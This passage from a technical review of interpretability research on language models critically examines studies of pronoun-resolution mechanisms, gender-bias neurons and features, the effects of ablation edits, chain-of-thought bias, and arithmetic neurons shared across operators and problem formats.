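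A more direct test would be to zero one gender neuron and compare the effect across many occupations, as Nikankin and colleagues compared prompts that did and did not fit a heuristic. The preference should shrink for "nurse", "secretary" and "librarian" alike if the neuron carries a common signal, but only for certain words if it implements a rule for those words. The overlap across 1,000 sentences suggests that Llama-7B has some neurons of each kind.

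## Competition between context, recency and stereotype

After "The nurse said that", the occupation is a model's only clue to the pronoun. Longer texts often state which pronoun a person uses, so there is a right answer. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called pronoun fidelity, in which a text states someone's pronoun and the model has to reuse it. Models did this reliably only when the text was about one person. Adding a single sentence about a second person with a different pronoun sharply reduced accuracy.

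Trinley and colleagues looked for the causes inside ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In their example of the technician ("they") and the customer ("she"), the model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". They considered three mechanisms:

- *Context binding* stores the technician and "they" as a unit and retrieves them together, which gives "they".
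- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun, which gives "she".
- *Stereotype* follows the usual association of the occupation and ignores the text, which gives "he".

When the text mentioned only one person, the models chose the right pronoun in 52% to 94% of cases. With a second person, accuracy fell to between 43% and 82%, where guessing would give 33%.

### Isolating one mechanism

To find where a model represents each mechanism, Trinley and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn which part of the residual stream (a subspace) to copy from a source text into a base text. They did this only in the six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After searching every second layer for the best place to swap, they trained on three sets of 14,400 text pairs. In each set, two mechanisms agree and the remaining one differs:

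| Set | Base text | Source text | Mechanisms that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | technician "they", customer "he" | technician "she" | recency and stereotype ("he") |
| Recency | technician "they", customer "she" | technician "he" | context and stereotype ("he") |
| Stereotype | technician "they", customer "she" | technician "she" | context and recency ("she") |

In the context set, nothing in the base text favours "she". The answer should change to "she" if the subspace carries the technician's stated pronoun, and otherwise stay "they" or "he".

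The stereotype set is harder to interpret. In the published example, both texts are about a technician, so the stereotype is "he" before and after the swap. If the model already predicted "he", the result would count as a success for the stereotype mechanism even if the swap did nothing. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that three pronouns are too few to represent every mechanism in one dataset, but they don't report how often the expected pronoun appeared without a swap.

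### Two mechanisms or three?

The search found a suitable layer for every mechanism in all six models. At the best layer, 60% to 100% of swaps produced the expected pronoun. After full training, the range was 25% to 100%, and no mechanism did best in every case. If the sets isolate the mechanisms as intended, each mechanism should do best on its own set. This happened in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and set, compared with six expected by chance.

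Trinley and colleagues then tested the subspace for each mechanism on all three sets without further training. Averaged over the six models, the success rates were:

| Subspace | Context set | Recency set | Stereotype set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context binding | 44% | 42% | 63% |
| Recency | 58% | 82% | 36% |
| Stereotype | 52% | 44% | 67% |

The recency subspace is distinct from the other two and did best on the recency set in every model. The context and stereotype subspaces had nearly the same results across the tests, and the context subspace did not do best on the context set in any model. Trinley and colleagues describe these two as overlapping but still conclude that there are three separable subspaces. The cross-test results fit two subspaces better, one tied to the occupation and one to the latest pronoun.

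The search method may also inflate the success rates. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found on other tasks that distributed alignment search often changes the output more than copying the whole vector does. This can happen when parts of a vector have opposing effects. If one part raises the score of "she" by 3 and the rest lowers it by 1 (invented figures), copying everything raises it by only 2. A search that favors larger effects will select the first part. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to training objectives that favor larger effects, including cross-entropy, which Trinley and colleagues use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises a related concern, that swapping a subspace can activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused, although other researchers dispute this interpretation. Copying the whole vector at the same layer would show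 how much of each success rate comes from the search.

### What the mixture explains

Since no single mechanism accounted for the answers, Trinley and colleagues combined them, this time in all ten models. They copied the whole residual stream vector from source to base, without a learned subspace, and recorded the probabilities of the three pronouns. They then fitted a formula in which each mechanism raises the logit of one pronoun:

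$$\text{logit}(a) = w_C\,[a=c] + w_R(r)\,[a=r] + w_S(s)\,[a=s]$$

Here $c$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns that context, recency and stereotype favour, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The effects add up, as in a bag of heuristics. In the technician example, invented weights of 1 for context, 2 for recency and 1 for stereotype would give "she" 58% and the other two pronouns 21% each.

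Trinley and colleagues report that this mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. These figures are Jensen-Shannon similarities, which measure how close two probability distributions are, not how often the mixture predicts the model's answer. If the model gives "she" 50%, "he" 40% and "they" 10%, and the mixture gives them 40%, 50% and 10%, the mixture predicts the wrong pronoun but the similarity is still 0.99. Giving all three pronouns equal probability would score 0.95 against a model that splits 60/20/20, and 0.83 against one that splits 80/10/10.

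The method comes from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, who studied how models retrieve an item from a list of 20 groups, such as what Ann loves. With 20 candidates, equal probabilities scored only about 0.5, while their mixture scored 0.95 on data they had not used for fitting. Trinley and colleagues report neither an equal-probability baseline nor a separate test set. They also don't publish the fitted weights, but they do show what happens without some of the terms:

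| Terms in the mixture | Average over ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.96 | 0.915–0.995 |
| Without context | 0.96 | 0.915–0.994 |
| Without recency | 0.95 | 0.871–0.991 |
| Without stereotype | 0.94 | 0.859–0.987 |
| Stereotype only | 0.94 | 0.870–0.991 |
| Recency only | 0.94 | 0.856–0.985 |
| Context only | 0.89 | 0.700–0.980 |

They conclude that recency and stereotype provide most of the signal, while context binding contributes little and can even add noise. In OLMo-2 13B, for example, dropping the context term raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. That should not happen in a well-fitted mixture, because the full version could match the smaller one by setting the context weight to zero. Perhaps the fitting stopped too early, or the scores come from different data than the fit. Either way, differences of 0.02 mean little. The comparison also favours recency and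 stereotype because each gets a separate weight for each pronoun, while context gets one weight for all three.

The models' ordinary answers are stronger evidence against this conclusion. When the first person's pronoun was "they" and the text mentioned a second person, Gemma-2-9B answered correctly 81% of the time. Neither stereotype nor recency would give the correct answer in these texts, because the model doesn't favour "they" for any of the 60 occupations without context, and the second person's pronoun always differs from the first person's. The model may bind "they" to the occupation, or it may follow a cruder rule and repeat the first pronoun in the text, which is also always correct here. The mixture describes answers after patching, which may be why it gives context so little weight.

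Some models also seem to prefer one pronoun regardless of the mechanisms. When the text mentioned a second person, OLMo-2 7B was right on 99% of the "he" texts and 5% of the "they" texts, although without context it favours "she" for nearly every occupation. OLMo-2 1B favours "he" for all 60 occupations, so what counts as its stereotype doesn't depend on the occupation.

### Two copying routes

Trinley and colleagues also searched the six smaller models for attention heads that bring the pronoun to the final position. They distinguish a *concept-level* route, which retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, from a *token-level* route, which copies the latest pronoun as a word. For each route, they took 50 pairs of texts that differed in the order of the sentences about the two people, and patched each head's output from one order into the other. They then switched off the highest-scoring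 heads on 50 further texts.

Switching off a few concept-level heads greatly lowered accuracy in some models. In OLMo-2 1B, switching off 11 heads lowered it from 94% to 16%, and in Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 29 lowered it from 88% to 30%. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy fell by only 4 points, no more than with random heads.

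Token-level copying seems to involve more heads. OLMo-2 1B's accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after 72 of them were removed, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-level head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues see this as evidence that the routes compete. They also suggest that context binding and stereotype overlap because both use the concept-level route. They did not trace single neurons, so it is unclear whether gender neurons like those in Llama-7B are the source of the stereotype.

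The heads clearly matter, but what they copy is less certain. A head that retrieves the technician's pronoun regardless of sentence order should write nearly the same output in both orders, so patching it would give a score near zero. The high-scoring heads must therefore carry something that changes with the order. In the published token-level example, the technician's sentence comes last, so repeating the latest pronoun would be correct, and it is unclear why weakening recency should help.

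All of these tests use English texts with at most one other person and only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". *GRUFF* (2026) adapts the task to German, where articles and nouns must also agree with the pronoun in grammatical gender. A model can use these extra cues, so it may use different mechanisms in German.

### Written reasoning and biased answers

In the pronoun task, the models answer immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting instead asks a model to write out its reasoning first, which could give it a chance to notice that a stereotype is not evidence. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested this on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One question describes a woman and a man who stayed behind after an event and asks who was acting irrationally. The options are a stereotypical answer, an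 anti-stereotypical answer and a version of "cannot be determined", which is always correct. Besides this abstention rate, Pearman and colleagues measured

$$\text{Diff-Bias} = \frac{m_s - m_a}{M}$$

where $m_s$ and $m_a$ are the numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers and $M$ is the number of questions.

Written reasoning helped two models on BBQ, the benchmark that contains the question above. Llama3-8B's abstentions rose from 43% to 76%, and Mistral-7B's from 64% to 95%. On another benchmark, StereoSet, Llama3-8B also abstained more often, but its answers became more one-sided. Abstentions rose from 32% to 40%, mainly because anti-stereotypical answers fell from 27% to 20%. Stereotypical answers barely changed, so Diff-Bias rose from 0.15 to 0.20. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, did worse on SocioEconomicQA, a set of questions about money. Its abstentions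 fell from 85% to 68%, and its stereotypical answers rose from 13% to 27%.

The figures for the other two models are hard to use. Written reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on BBQ from 98% to 97% in the main results, but from 95% to 55% in the appendix. Qwen2.5-32B has a Diff-Bias of −1 on BBQ, which would require every answer to be anti-stereotypical, but it abstained more than 99% of the time.

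### Attention, hidden states and failed reasoning

Pearman and colleagues also compared how much attention each head gave to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options on StereoSet, using the two Qwen2.5 models and QwQ. The option the model chose received more attention, and the two options received roughly equal attention when it abstained. The largest differences occurred in a few clusters of heads, such as heads 22 to 27 around layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B. Written reasoning made attention more balanced but did not consistently reduce the imbalance in these clusters. Pearman and colleagues think the clusters are decisive in choosing the answer. However, they did not test this by switching heads off, and they measured attention after adding the chosen answer to the prompt, so the choice may have caused some of the pattern.

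Pearman and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states to predict from a single layer's vector which type of answer the model had chosen. Most probes did this well with and without written reasoning, even in layers with little biased attention. They conclude that gender bias remains in the model's representations. But the probes used the vector at the answer token, which should contain information about the chosen answer whether or not the model is biased. The samples were also small. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy on StereoSet fell from 100% to 85% with written reasoning, a difference of about six test prompts.

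To study how the reasoning fails, three of the researchers labeled 257 reasoning texts and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Coherent reasoning was about equally common before biased answers and before abstentions. Abstentions typically followed a statement that the question didn't give enough information. Before biased answers, some texts contained general claims about men or women, while others contained invented details missing from the question, references to supposed studies or grammatical objections to an option. Sometimes the final answer contradicted the reasoning.

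Claims about gender and appeals to studies appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, which Pearman and colleagues say was released after the training cutoffs of all five models. They infer that the models had learned to abstain on familiar benchmarks. Some reasoning texts repeated, word for word, BBQ material that was not in the prompt, which supports this inference. But statistics are also a natural way to answer a question about who misses bill payments, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

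Pearman and colleagues limited the reasoning to 200 tokens, and some texts broke off before reaching a conclusion. They attribute QwQ's poor results to "overthinking", but QwQ was trained to reason at length and may have run out of tokens.

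## Removing gender bias by editing neurons and features

Written reasoning leaves a model's components unchanged, but researchers have also tried to remove gender bias by switching off the neurons or features that seem to carry it. This is a possible remedy and also a test of how the bias works. If the link between "nurse" and "she" depends on its own components, a model without them should stop favouring "she" after "nurse" but still choose it after "mother", and it should add 3 and 5 as well as before. If the same components also carry the meaning of "mother", no choice of neurons can remove the stereotype without affecting that meaning too.

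### Choosing what to switch off

Yu and Ananiadou's 2024 paper on arithmetic also tried to reduce gender bias by editing only 18 neurons. They selected the neurons using comparative neuron analysis, which can compare one neuron across two prompts as well as across two versions of a model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, selected neurons with gradients instead. They adapted integrated gradients, which can score a neuron by multiplying its activation by the average slope of an answer's probability as that activation grows from zero to its normal value. Their version, integrated gap gradients, uses the slope of the gap between two groups' probabilities rather than the slope of one answer's probability. For example, a neuron that has an activation of 2 and raises the probabilities of "he" and "she" by 0.1 each per unit of activation would score 0.2 for either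 word but zero for the gap, because it favours neither gender. Liu and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. However, the score doesn't distinguish justified gaps from unjustified ones, so a neuron that raises "she" after "mother" may score the same as one that raises it after "nurse".

SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), relies on a person to judge which features to remove. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then inspected the sparse features it depended on and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced biographies, the edited classifier relied much less on gender and identified occupations more accurately. This test is lenient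 in one respect, because a classifier that only has to name an occupation can lose the information that "mother" is female without performing worse, while a language model can't.

### What a screened edit costs

In their 2025 paper, Yu and Ananiadou added a check for side effects. Llama-7B has 483,328 neurons and attention units, too many to test one by one, so they narrowed the search in three steps:

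1. They ranked neurons on sentences such as "The nurse is a woman" and took 150 candidates. These were the 50 MLP neurons and 50 attention units that contributed most directly to the prediction, plus the 50 earlier MLP neurons that did most to activate those attention units.
2. They excluded candidates that act at the marker that opens the text, because such neurons also support unrelated tasks.
3. They switched off the candidates one at a time, measured the effects on gender bias and arithmetic, and used these to choose 50 for the final edit.

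They compared this screened edit with a cruder one, which switches off the 50 highest-ranked neurons without the last two steps, and with fine-tuning on 1,000 sentences that reverse the model's preferences:

| Llama-7B | Original | Screened edit | Cruder edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score (higher is better) | 58.5 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Gap between paired sentences (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
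| Physical common sense | 78.8% | 78.8% | 53.2% | 76.6% |
| School science | 70.7% | 70.5% | 25.4% | 62.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 63.5% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 55.5% |
| Arithmetic | 51.9% | 52.0% | 2.0% | 54.2% |

The cruder edit has the best StereoSet score, but it severely damages the model. On the first three ability tests, the edited model does little better than random guessing would, given that the common-sense questions have two options and the others usually have four. Some of the neurons the edit removes are necessary for many tasks.

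The StereoSet score can rise even as a model gets worse. Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a nonsensical version, and the score combines two percentages:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \cdot \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

LMS measures how often the model prefers a meaningful version to the nonsensical one, and SS measures how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 67.5 would score 58.5. If damage lowered its LMS to 70.4 but left it with no preference between the stereotype and its opposite, its score would rise to 70.4. These component figures are invented, but they show that damaging a model can raise its score, which is why other tests are needed too.

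The paired-sentence gap has the same weakness, because a model that can barely distinguish good sentences from bad ones will also show little preference between "he" and "she". In Llama2-7B, switching off the 50 neurons with the largest activations cut this gap from 1.02 to 0.08, far below the screened edit's 0.84, but it also cut arithmetic accuracy from 55.0% to zero.

The screened edit avoids this damage but removes little bias. Across five models, it narrowed the paired-sentence gap by 6% to 19%. The StereoSet score rose by 3.1 points in Llama-7B, by at most 1.5 points in three other models, and not at all in Llama2-7B. Fine-tuning reduced bias more on both measures in all five models, but usually with some loss of accuracy in school science. Arithmetic accuracy did not change in Llama-7B, but the researchers used arithmetic to choose the neurons, so the other three abilities are better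 tests for damage. They held up well except in Llama3-8B, where accuracy in school science fell by 2.5 points.

Some of the remaining reduction may not come from weaker stereotypes. In Llama-7B, the male version of Yu and Ananiadou's sentences had the lower entropy in 80% to 94% of pairs, depending on the category of words. An edit that weakened this general lean towards male words would narrow the gap without changing how the model treats "nurse" compared with "guard". Yu and Ananiadou also didn't test whether the edited models still knew the gender of words such as "mother", which is the knowledge most at risk.

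### Stereotypes and word meanings in shared circuits

Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to test for this kind of damage. Its prompts vary in their subject and in the type of gendered answer. For example, "The nurse is nice, isn't" tests a stereotype, while "The sister is nice, isn't" tests factual gender. Others have "female" or "male" as the answer instead of a pronoun, or use a name as the subject.

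Researchers looked for the smallest circuit in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each type of prompt. In Llama, the pronoun circuits for stereotypical and factual nouns shared 46% of their combined connections. The stereotype circuit recovered 87% of performance on factual nouns, close to the factual circuit's 88%, but the factual circuit recovered only 75% on stereotypical nouns. This asymmetry suggests that the model may process stereotypes through many of the connections it uses for factual gender, plus some that are specific to stereotypes.

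Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual gender and gender stereotypes are "severely entangled". Llama's three factual pronoun circuits, for names, factual nouns and explicit words such as "woman", shared 40% to 46% of their connections with the stereotype circuit. That overlap is large, but smaller than the 57% to 67% they shared with one another.

Veloso and Schütze's most striking example also has a simpler explanation. In Llama, the circuit for answering "female" or "male" about stereotypical subjects recovered 100% of performance when the subject was a pronoun, as in "She identifies as", even though the circuits for the two tasks share only 8% of their combined connections. The stereotype circuit is probably much larger and contains most of the other one, and a large enough circuit can do many tasks. Circuits transfer well even between different kinds of answer. Those for "female" and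 "male" answers recovered 77% of performance on average on prompts with such answers and 73% on prompts answered with a pronoun. Veloso and Schütze don't report results for a circuit from a task unrelated to gender, which would show how much transfer to expect even between unrelated tasks.

### What happens when the shared neurons go

The neuron experiments are better evidence of entanglement. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to find the 50 neurons that contributed most to "female" and "male" answers about stereotypical subjects, and set them to zero. They also tested the edited models on DiFair, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some with gender cues and some without. The table shows the gap between the probabilities of male and female words, in percentage points:

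| Prompts | Llama, before | Llama, after | OLMo, before | OLMo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotypical | 21.8 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 11.0 |
| GKnow, factual | 43.8 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| DiFair, no gender cues | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair, gender cues | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

In Llama, the gap shrank by about two thirds both on DiFair sentences that justified a gender preference and on those that didn't. In the other rows, the reductions on the two kinds of sentence were also proportionally similar within each model. The edit seems to weaken one gender signal that the model uses for both stereotypes and facts, which is roughly what would be expected if many neurons push the prediction along a single scale.

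Factual answers changed less than the gaps suggest because they started with a larger lead. Llama's share of correct factual answers fell from 100% to 89.6%, while its share of stereotypical answers fell from 78.8% to 52.5%. Its share of anti-stereotypical answers also fell slightly, and its share of neutral answers rose from zero to 30%.

If separate neurons encoded stereotypes, switching them off should reduce bias without affecting factual knowledge. Veloso and Schütze tested this in Llama by switching off 50 of the neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical subjects but not for factual ones. This changed none of the model's preferred answers and shifted the average probability of the stereotypical answer by only 0.3 points. Switching off 50 random neurons had even less effect. These results are good evidence against a small, separate set of bias neurons, but they don't rule out a separate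 set of hundreds of neurons that each have a weak effect.

The shared neurons may also have more to do with producing the answer than with the stereotype. When Llama answered with a pronoun, 70 of its top 100 neurons were the same for stereotypical and factual nouns. When it answered "female" or "male", 57 were the same. But for stereotypical nouns, the two kinds of answer shared only 9 of their top 100 neurons. The important neurons therefore depend heavily on which words the model has to produce. One of the shared pronoun neurons, neuron 6390 of layer 30, promotes "his" and "himself" and suppresses "he", so it affects grammatical form rather than gender. A neuron that helps the model output "she" will matter for both "nurse" and "mother", even if other neurons link each noun to a gender separately.

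The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average activations instead of zero, Llama's factual answers fell only from 100% to 98.9%, while its stereotypical answers fell from 78.8% to 68.8%. In OLMo, the same change reduced factual answers from 98.9% to 73.1%, a larger drop than the one in stereotypical answers, from 77.5% to 61.3%. The Llama result indicates that an edit that reduces bias while preserving most factual answers may be possible.

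A researcher who used only a bias benchmark would miss most of this damage. On the 104 StereoSet sentences that Veloso and Schütze used, zeroing the 50 neurons in Llama reduced stereotypical choices from 65.4% to 60.6% and raised anti-stereotypical ones from 20.2% to 23.1%. This apparent improvement amounts to five fewer stereotypical choices and three more anti-stereotypical ones. These figures don't show that the same model now gets one in ten factual questions wrong.

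A lower probability for the stereotypical pronoun can also mean that the model is less likely to produce any pronoun. Veloso and Schütze switched off five neurons in OLMo and counted the parts of speech among the ten most likely next words on stereotypical pronoun prompts. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

### Removing features while keeping names

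Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from sparse autoencoder features. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight occupations and asked it to write "Male" or "Female" after each. The names have expected answers, so they test recognition, while the occupations test for stereotypes. For each occupation, the researchers measured how far the labels departed from an even split:

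$$\text{KL} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{0.5}$$

The reported figures fit base-2 logarithms, which make the result 0 for an even split and 1 if an occupation always gets the same label.

Shan and Mueller selected 100 features in each layer and switched them off at the name or occupation. They ranked features by one of two methods: attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on the probability of the answer, or how closely the feature's activation correlates with a label. Attribution features found with names gave the best result for gender. Average bias across the occupations fell by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and accuracy on names rose slightly, from 87.3% to 88.0%. They infer that stereotyping and recognition use independent mechanisms.

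However, three of the 41 occupations account for almost all of the fall in bias. The KL value fell by 0.59 for "cook" and by 0.54 for both "CEO" and "supervisor", which together lower the average by 0.041 out of a total fall of 0.042. Nearly all the other values stayed the same. The lists contained each occupation eight times, and a fall of 0.54 is exactly what one changed label out of eight produces. The main result may therefore come from about three changed labels out of 328. An edit that changes so few answers about occupations could easily leave answers about names unchanged, even if the model used the same mechanism for both.

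Their test on Winogender is more convincing. Winogender has 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of them the right answer goes against the occupation's usual gender. Switching off attribution features found with occupations raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82% to 83%, so the model seems to have relied less on stereotypes without getting worse at the task. But all four ways of choosing features gave nearly the same improvement, and Shan and Mueller report no comparison with random features, so the gain may not depend on finding the right features.

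The edits also had drawbacks. Removing the same occupation-based attribution features lowered bias on the occupation lists by only 3.5%, and it raised the perplexity of the output by 70.5%, which means the text became much less predictable to another language model. Nearly all the labels were still valid. Removing the features also made the model worse at assigning education levels to occupations. Its answers moved 34% further from the levels in US labour statistics.

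The clearest failure was on education, where removing the attribution features found for education itself moved the answers 75.5% further from the statistics because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. For "teacher", a quarter of its answers were "Master" before the edit, and all of them were "Bachelor" afterwards. Removing features chosen by correlation instead brought the answers 30.7% closer to the statistics. Occupation is evidence about education, so an edit that cuts the connection between them removes knowledge as well as bias.

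Removing the attribution features for education lowered gender bias by 9.7%, more than removing the ones found with gendered names. This is hard to explain if each kind of bias has its own mechanism. The strongest features that Shan and Mueller describe respond to dates, numbers, technical language and computer code. They suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence and associates competence with certain groups. These features might also just help the model fill in a structured list, which would explain why removing them makes the output less regular.

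### Models, units or tests

The two studies used different models, which could explain part of the disagreement. GKnow shows that Llama and OLMo can respond differently to the same kind of ablation. Shan and Mueller found similar directions of change in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, with gender bias falling by about 24% and name recognition holding up. They couldn't repeat the experiment in Llama because the available sparse autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use, so no model has been through both studies' tests.

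Sparse features might separate stereotypes from facts better than neurons do, since they are meant to isolate single concepts. But an edit that removes 100 features per layer is not very precise, and the features described don't look specific to gender. Where the researchers intervened may matter more. Shan and Mueller switched off features only at the name or occupation, which left untouched the neurons that produce "Male" or "Female" at the next position. Veloso and Schütze apparently zeroed neurons throughout the text, which would also disable the ones that produce the answer.

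The results probably differ mainly because the tests differ. Shan and Mueller counted correct labels, which can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of them. When Veloso and Schütze removed only ten neurons from Llama, its accuracy on factual questions fell from 100% to 98.9%, but the gap between male and female words shrank by 12%. Judged only by the number of correct answers, this edit would also seem to preserve recognition. Shan and Mueller's result also depends on the prompt format. When they asked for the label before the word, removing features still lowered gender bias but also made the model worse at recognising names.

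The evidence for entanglement is stronger, but it mostly concerns neurons close to the answer. A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of edit to one model, adjust each until it removed the same amount of bias, and compare the probability gaps for words such as "mother". If editing features at the occupation word preserved those gaps and editing late neurons didn't, the stereotype would be separable when the model processes a word like "nurse" but no longer separable by the time it predicts "she".

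## Whether arithmetic neurons work across formats and problems

Many of the neurons behind gender stereotypes also help the model use the meaning of words such as "mother". Similarly, the neurons that help complete "226 - 68 =" might also help the model compute 226 + 68, solve a word problem about someone who gives away 68 of 226 apples, or count months on a calendar.

### The four operators

Nikankin and colleagues identified 3,200 important neurons for each arithmetic operator in Llama3-8B. On average, two operators share about 70% of these neurons. Two random sets of that size would share only about 45 neurons, or 1.4%.

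The attention heads in Llama3-8B's circuits overlap heavily too. All six subtraction heads also belong to the multiplication circuit, every division head appears in the addition or multiplication circuit, and only one addition head is unique to its circuit. But 12 of the 20 multiplication heads appear in no other circuit.

A neuron that matters for two operators may do something different for each. The vector at the equals sign contains information about the operator, so one neuron could respond to small operands in addition and to a range of results in subtraction. The operators may therefore share fewer heuristics than they do neurons.

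### Symbols, code and word problems

The format of a problem can greatly affect whether a model solves it. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as bare symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The smallest model got 73.3% right as code but 21.0% as symbols. These gaps could arise because each format uses different neurons, or because the same neurons work less well in some formats.

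The computation occurs at a similar depth across formats. In each of the three formats, layer 19 of Llama-3-8B was the first where linear probes recovered the answer more than half the time. Naganna and colleagues also ranked neurons separately for each operator and format, using 100 correctly answered prompts per ranking, and looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap, as a share of the three sets combined, was largest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included more. They conclude that the formats share a small core of neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

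For Llama-3-8B, the formats share between 733 and 803 important neurons, depending on the operator. If these come from the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, as the method implies, they make up about a quarter of each format's set. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one neuron, so it doesn't explain the result. But operators overlap more than formats do. If one operator's set shares 70% of its neurons with each of two others, at least 40% must be common to all three. Changing the format may therefore change the important neurons more than changing the operator does, although the two studies ranked neurons differently.

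Naganna and colleagues then tested the common neurons with two ablations on 100 further prompts per operator and format. In the *keep-only* test, they replaced the activations of all late MLP neurons except the common ones with averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when they drew the common neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer. It rose more slowly for multiplication and division. In the *knockout* test, they replaced only the common neurons' activations with averages, and faithfulness fell quickly. Ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

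These tests show that the common neurons matter in every format, at least while the attention heads and earlier layers remain intact. But the random control is weak, because the common neurons are by definition among the highest-ranked in each format. Knocking out neurons that rank just as highly, but in only one format, would show whether the common ones are especially important.

### Repairing a failed answer

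Suppose Llama-3-8B correctly answers 322 when 23 × 14 is written in code but answers 312 when it is written in symbols. Naganna and colleagues looked for such pairs, up to 600 for each operator and direction. They copied the common neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and left everything else unchanged.

Copying the activations of neurons drawn from the top 50 per layer repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90%, while copying from code gave less consistent results that worsened as the set of neurons grew. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

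In the successful run, the model has already computed the answer, so copying neurons from it may simply add 322 to the failed run's output. Many of the copied neurons promote particular results directly, and the copied layers include those from 19 onwards, where probes can already decode the answer. Despite its high repair rates, the experiment therefore shows only that these neurons can produce the right answer in a symbolic prompt, not that they would have calculated it there.

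Copying from a successful run with different operands would help distinguish these possibilities. If copying from 15 × 20 made the model answer 300, the neurons would be carrying a finished answer. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched operands, but they mention only the random neurons when discussing their results. Copying only layers 16 to 18, before the answer is easy to read, would also help, because the later layers would then have to finish the calculation.

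The transfer also can't show why the model failed. Replacing the late neurons' activations would repair the answer even if the error began earlier, such as when an attention head gave those neurons the wrong information about an operand. The two directions Naganna and colleagues report both repair symbolic prompts, so they provide little evidence about failures in word problems, where the model could also misread the text.

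### Do the neurons keep their roles?

If the formats use the same heuristics, a neuron should respond to the same pattern in each. Naganna and colleagues labelled the common neurons separately in symbols, code and words, then compared the labels. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Operator | Same labels in all three formats | Expected by chance | Average overlap between two formats |
|---|---|---|---|
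| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

The exact match averages only 30.6%, but it is a strict measure because a neuron can have several labels and all of them must agree. A neuron labeled "result range" and "result remainder" in symbols but only "result range" in code would not count as a match, even though half its labels agree. The overlap measure, which includes such partial matches, averages 0.75.

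Both measures are lenient in other ways. They compare only broad families of labels, so a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 600 to 630 in code would count as a match. For direct heuristics, the labels also depend on the neuron's value vector, which is the same in every format, so some agreement is built in. The chance baseline doesn't correct for this because it shuffles labels between neurons.

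The exact match was lower in the smaller models, averaging 23.1% with 3 billion parameters and 16.7% with 1 billion. When the smallest model did addition, the number of labels for digit patterns in the result fell from 160 in code to 87 in word problems, while the number for digit patterns in the operands rose from 160 to 228. So the neurons that matter in every format have similar roles across formats, but the evidence that each applies one fixed rule is much weaker than the repair rates might suggest.

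### Working out which operation to use

To solve a word problem, a model has to infer the operation from a word such as "buys" or "eats", whereas "5 + 3 =" states it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, separated this step from the arithmetic in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. They asked for either a number or an expression such as $x - y$, and found that without written reasoning the models were better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points in calculation and 6.7 points in writing symbolic expressions.

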